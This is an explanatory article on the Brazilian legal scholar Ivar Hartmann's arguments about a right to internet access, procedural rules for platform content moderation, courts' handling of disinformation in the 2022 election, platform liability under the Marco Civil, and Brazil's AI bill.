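The Supreme Court has its own software for sorting legal texts, Victor, which it developed with the University of Brasília in 2018 to classify case documents and identify the most common issues. (Fabiano Hartmann Peixoto, who has written about Victor, is a different person.) The selected works on Ivar Hartmann's Notre Dame Law School page include nothing on judges or courts using AI. According to Insper, he and Nunes argue in the ranking paper that legal scholars should use quantitative methods to study the higher courts' case law because the field still relies on subjective and unsystematic approaches.

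## What has he argued about online speech, platforms and AI regulation?

Hartmann's early work on the internet was about getting people connected. He later turned to who removes their posts, by what procedure, and how much of this judges should decide. He doesn't trust courts or platforms to police speech alone, and he wants laws that make platforms follow fair procedures and share moderation with their users.

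### A right to internet access

In his 2009 dissertation, Hartmann concluded that Brazil's constitution protects internet access as a social right. *A right to free internet?* (2013) examines whether such a right would let people demand a free connection from the state. He thought governments worried less about losing some freedom to censor than about having to give everyone broadband, so he concentrated on the right's "positive dimension", meaning what a state must do for people.

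Finland already required private telecom companies to offer people a broadband connection of at least 1 megabit per second, and Estonia promised everyone free access in public libraries to public information online. Neither law gave every household free broadband, and Hartmann didn't argue for that either. In countries where courts enforce social rights, he thought people should be able to claim a connection only if they couldn't get one themselves and the lack of it kept them from living with dignity. He also thought judges should consider the state's budget and let the state extend access in stages.

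He thought, though, that a government should have less freedom to abolish a programme to get people online once it has one, and that courts should look harder at a programme that leaves out a disadvantaged group. A family that could afford broadband would gain nothing from these rules, but residents of a poor district left out of a city's free wifi scheme might have a good case.

The best-known opponent Hartmann discusses is Vinton Cerf, one of the two developers of the protocol on which the internet runs. Cerf saw human rights as timeless and intrinsic to people, and denied that internet access could be one, though he allowed that it might be a civil right. His objection does little to weaken Hartmann's main claim, which is about constitutional rights that judges can recognise as society changes.

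The objection that freedom of expression already covers internet access is harder to answer. Hartmann replied that a separate right would deter some things that free speech might not, and cited authoritarian Middle Eastern governments' attempts to shut down the internet in early 2011. But free speech already seems to forbid shutdowns, since they silence people. The state's duty to provide access is a better reason for a separate right, because free speech seldom obliges governments to supply anything.

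Hartmann also argued in the article that the internet had made free speech easier to promote. In older media, a government that wanted to give more people a voice had to make a newspaper or broadcaster carry their words, through a right of reply or a "must-carry" rule, which limited the owner's freedom of speech. With the internet, a government could connect people without forcing anyone to publish their words.

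That is still true of the connection itself. But most people now speak online through a few large platforms, which choose what to show and what to remove. A law that makes a platform keep a post up raises the same conflict as a law that makes a newspaper print a letter.

### Why not leave it to the courts?

By the time of his 2018 thesis on expression, honour and hate online, Hartmann was studying the disputes that arise once people have internet access, and he has remained critical of how courts handle them. He said at an Insper conference in April 2022 that the free speech rulings the Supreme Court cites most give lower courts nothing they can use to decide a case. The journalist Tiago Cordeiro covered the conference in *Liberdade de expressão na era digital traz novos desafios para a jurisprudência*.

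Others at the conference described much the same problem. Fábio Carvalho Leite, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, said that no specific rule governs most civil disputes over speech, so courts have only vague constitutional provisions and scholarly criteria that settle little. Rafael Bellem de Lima of Insper said that Brazilian courts decide case by case, sometimes for the speaker and sometimes against, without committing to standards in advance.

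Hartmann went further in *Tribunais não podem ser única esperança contra conteúdo abusivo nas redes*, a July 2022 interview with Cordeiro, where he said there was no quantitative evidence that courts in Latin America had helped to suppress hate speech systematically. He had just published an article on the subject with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research organisation. In his view, the main problem is a culture of hate and the online spaces where it grows, and judges who rule on single posts do little about either. He added that Brazilian courts have tended not to punish racist statements presented as humour.

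He also criticised the platforms, saying that ten years of self-regulation had produced terrible results. He argued that hiring more Latin American moderators would not be enough. He wanted the law to require platforms to let organised civil society groups and ordinary users take part in moderation, so that their participation would not depend on the companies' generosity.

This proposal is less well supported than the criticism behind it. Hartmann claimed only that organised groups had the potential to do much better than courts and platforms acting alone, and he gave no figures on their results so far. Groups that volunteer to moderate can also have their own political aims. A law would have to settle who may take part and who can overrule them.

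### Rules for removing posts

Hartmann makes his most general proposal in *A new framework for online content moderation* (2020). He compares how institutions identified and countered excesses in speech until about three decades ago with how they do it today. He uses the contrast to try to expose assumptions about communication that lawmakers, lawyers and judges still hold despite the shift to a networked society, which they no longer suit. He then outlines a legal framework for how moderation should be carried out, and deliberately says little about which speech should be legal.

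According to Jornal do Tocantins' *Debate sobre fake news em redes sociais avança para eleições de 2022*, debate in Brazilian election campaigns used to centre on radio and television advertising, and the electoral court dealt with irregularities. Once the debate had spread to social media, platforms were removing posts under their own worldwide rules, after users reported the posts or software detected them. A defamatory post can break Brazilian law without breaking those rules, and may stay up until a judge orders its removal. Lawmakers who consider only what courts should prohibit will therefore miss most of the decisions that affect online speech.

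In a video essay for MediaWell, Hartmann describes the procedural rights he thinks platform users should have. A platform that removes a post should tell the user and explain why, whether or not the post was legal. If it removed the post for breaking its terms of service, the user should be able to appeal to a human reviewer rather than moderation software. Courts would enforce these rights without having to rule on the merits of the post, and no government agency would need to be involved, which he counts as a big advantage.

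He acknowledges that these ideas are not new. He traces them back at least to the Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards for fair moderation, and cites Germany's 2018 social media law and the European Union's Digital Services Act as legislative examples. Addressing an American audience, he contrasted procedural rights with the must-carry laws of some US states, which stop platforms from moderating certain speech. He thinks procedural rights raise far fewer legal problems.

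A video from the 2022 election campaign shows how the procedure would work. Itabira Online reported that the electoral court gave Twitter 24 hours to remove a post by the media company Brasil Paralelo. The reporting judge, Paulo de Tarso Sanseverino, had refused to order this because he saw nothing untrue in the video, but his colleagues overruled him. Alexandre de Moraes, the court's president, thought the video manipulated true premises to produce disinformation. Brasil Paralelo called the request to remove it censorship.

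Suppose that Twitter had removed the video on its own initiative, for breaking its rules on misinformation. Under Hartmann's procedure, it would have to notify Brasil Paralelo and explain the decision. Brasil Paralelo could appeal, perhaps arguing that every fact in the video was true, and a person at Twitter would have to consider its argument. If Twitter sent no explanation or let software reject the appeal, Brasil Paralelo could go to court. The judge would check whether Twitter had taken each step and could order it to take any it had missed, without deciding whether the video was misleading.

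Twitter could still follow the procedure correctly and keep the video down. The procedure is good at catching careless removals, such as when software misreads a post, but much weaker when a platform is determined to keep a post down. An appeal also takes time, and a video restored after the vote is of little use to a campaign.

Hartmann has not always opposed judges ruling on the merits. In late 2021 he told Folha de S.Paulo, in an article also carried by Jornal do Tocantins, that platforms were removing some posts he believed they had no legal right to remove, because basic free speech protections covered them. Human review may not help a user if the platform fully intends to remove the post, so someone outside the company has to decide that the post was lawful and must be restored.

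Congress was then debating this question in PL 2630, known as the fake news bill. Its main rules on moderation were close to Hartmann's and would have required platforms to be more transparent, notify users and hear their appeals. A Chamber working group had added a clause under which courts would reinstate public officials' accounts after abusive moderation. Judges would consider whether the official's use of the account had complied with fundamental rights and the principles of legality, impersonality, morality, publicity and efficiency.

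Diogo Rais, a law professor at Mackenzie University, objected that this would make the judge a new moderator with a new policy for these accounts. Hartmann thought the clause was an improvement, because judges were already restoring posts and accounts without any criteria for what counted as abusive. But he found the principles too open-ended and wanted the same protection for everyone. His first criticism is serious, because those five principles come from the constitution's rules for public administration, and it is hard to see how a judge would use "efficiency" to decide whether a post should stay online.

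### The courts and the 2022 election

PL 2630 did not become law before the 2022 election. The electoral court had made agreements with the main platforms, which in 2020 made it easier for the court to contact the companies about suspicious posts. Hartmann called these efforts important but thought a law on moderation and transparency would have made a difference.

Without a specific law, the Superior Electoral Court relied on its own powers. Ten days before the October 2022 run-off between President Jair Bolsonaro and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, it passed a resolution that gave platforms two hours to remove content the court had found to be disinformation. The resolution also let the court's president extend a ruling to identical content elsewhere. The Supreme Court upheld the resolution in a preliminary decision.

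Hartmann returned to this election in *The pitfalls of judicial intervention on disinformation* (2026), an article in the journal Information, Communication and Society that Notre Dame Law School lists among his works. The title suggests that the article is critical of such intervention. Three months before the vote, he had already criticized reliance on courts, telling Cordeiro that it means very few people decide what is true.

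The Brasil Paralelo ruling fits that description. Four of the electoral court's seven members voted to take the video down, disagreeing with the reporting judge about whether a set of true statements could amount to disinformation. Alexandre Pacheco da Silva, a researcher at FGV, had used a similar case as an example the year before in Jornal do Tocantins. He imagined someone sharing accurate information about a closed lawsuit against a political rival as if it were current. He doubted that a platform should judge that person's intention. A court may not be able to judge it much better in the middle of a campaign.

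In *Facing disinformation in democratic backsliding* (2024), Clara Iglesias Keller, who studies internet regulation, and Arguelhes, Hartmann's frequent co-author, take a more favourable view of the courts. They cover 2018 to 2022, when elected officials were themselves using disinformation to weaken elections and the courts. Brazil's high courts responded with removal orders, rules for social media and criminal proceedings. Keller and Arguelhes conclude that these measures were crucial to the resilience of Brazilian democracy, but raise the concern that the courts were expanding their own power.

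Their argument is strongest in the case Hartmann's proposals handle worst, when a president attacks the voting system during a campaign. Notices and appeals may be too slow, and volunteer moderators have little authority over a president, whereas a court can act within hours and force platforms to comply. It is hard to show how much the orders achieved. Brazil held its election and the winner took office, but nobody knows what would have happened without the court's interventions, and other factors may have mattered more.

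The two positions are also partly compatible, since courts may have helped democracy through an emergency and still have removed posts they should have left alone. The main disagreement is over whether such powers end with the emergency. Brazil's courts continued to play a large part. The Supreme Court investigated online disinformation after Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress in January 2023, and in August 2024 Moraes suspended X, formerly Twitter, across Brazil for several weeks because it disobeyed court orders.

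Hartmann's older research helps explain how the Supreme Court could take a more active role. I-CONnect, the blog of the International Journal of Constitutional Law, links this role to the court's power to set its own procedures, and cites as an example his 2017 article with Arguelhes on vista requests, which delay cases. The court's own rules did little to limit those delays, and may be just as weak a check when it acts quickly.

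### Platform liability

Under Article 19 of Brazil's main internet law, the Marco Civil da Internet of 2014, a platform was liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it, with exceptions for intimate images and copyright. A platform could therefore refuse someone's request to delete a defamatory post about them without risking damages, unless a judge had ordered the removal. The rule was meant to stop companies from deleting large numbers of lawful posts for fear of being sued.

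In *Between Courts and Congress* (2025), Hartmann and Beatriz Kira, a researcher at the University of Sussex, place this rule between the broad immunity that platforms have in the United States and the European system, in which a platform can become liable after a complaint. When they wrote, three of the eleven Supreme Court justices had voted in two pending cases about the rule. One case challenged Article 19 directly, and the other concerned whether platforms should monitor and remove offensive content without waiting for a judge.

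Hartmann and Kira argue that no ruling in either case could settle the larger problem. Liability for individual posts suits individual disputes, such as one over an insult, but it does much less about software that recommends content to millions of people. A platform might fill a user's feed with hundreds of misleading but legal posts, and a court order about any one of them would not change how the feed works.

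They therefore want further regulation alongside whatever liability rule the court adopted, and they consider a "duty of care", an idea that appeared in PL 2630. Such a duty generally requires a company to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm across its whole service, so a regulator would examine its systems rather than individual posts. Hartmann had also co-written a policy brief on the idea with Kira and Francisco Brito Cruz in January 2025.

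This goes beyond the procedural rights in Hartmann's video essay, where he welcomed the idea that courts could enforce them without a government agency. The two ideas can work together because procedural rights protect people whose posts a platform removes, while a duty of care covers what it promotes. But a duty of care needs supervision. Hartmann and Kira ask whether Brazil's existing institutions have the capacity to provide it, and their preliminary findings leave the question open.

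They also acknowledge that polarisation and heavy lobbying left Congress unable to pass a reform, even though a survey they cite found that 78% of Brazilians wanted stricter regulation of platforms. Hartmann and Julia Iunes had already found in 2020 that most of the recent bills would have made platforms more liable.

In June 2025, before Congress acted, the Supreme Court held Article 19 partly unconstitutional. It made platforms liable without a court order in many more situations, but kept the old rule for crimes against honour, such as defamation. It also created a duty of care for some of the most serious illegal content, which makes platforms liable if they systematically fail to prevent or remove it. The ruling brings part of what Hartmann and Kira were considering into Brazilian law, though through the courts rather than legislation, and it doesn't cover harmful recommendations of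 legal content.

### The AI bill

Hartmann's comments on Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, mostly concern where its ideas came from. In his video essay, he says Brazil had been on the verge of passing a bill that looked almost exactly like the European Union's AI law. He sees this as part of a longer trend, because Brazil had also modelled its data protection rules on Europe's. As legal systems move apart, he expects fewer researchers and officials in countries such as Brazil to look to the United States for ideas, even for solutions to isolated problems.

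He slightly overstates the likeness. For example, the version the Senate passed would make AI developers pay for copyrighted works they use in training, which the European law does not. But his point about influence doesn't require the bill to be an exact copy. It also doesn't show whether he thinks the bill is good for Brazil. According to IPIE, the research he presented to Congress also dealt with AI regulation.

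The Senate passed the bill in December 2024. A special committee of the Chamber of Deputies held a public hearing on it on 10 September 2025, according to the Chamber's official transcripts (Câmara dos Deputados, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2025).
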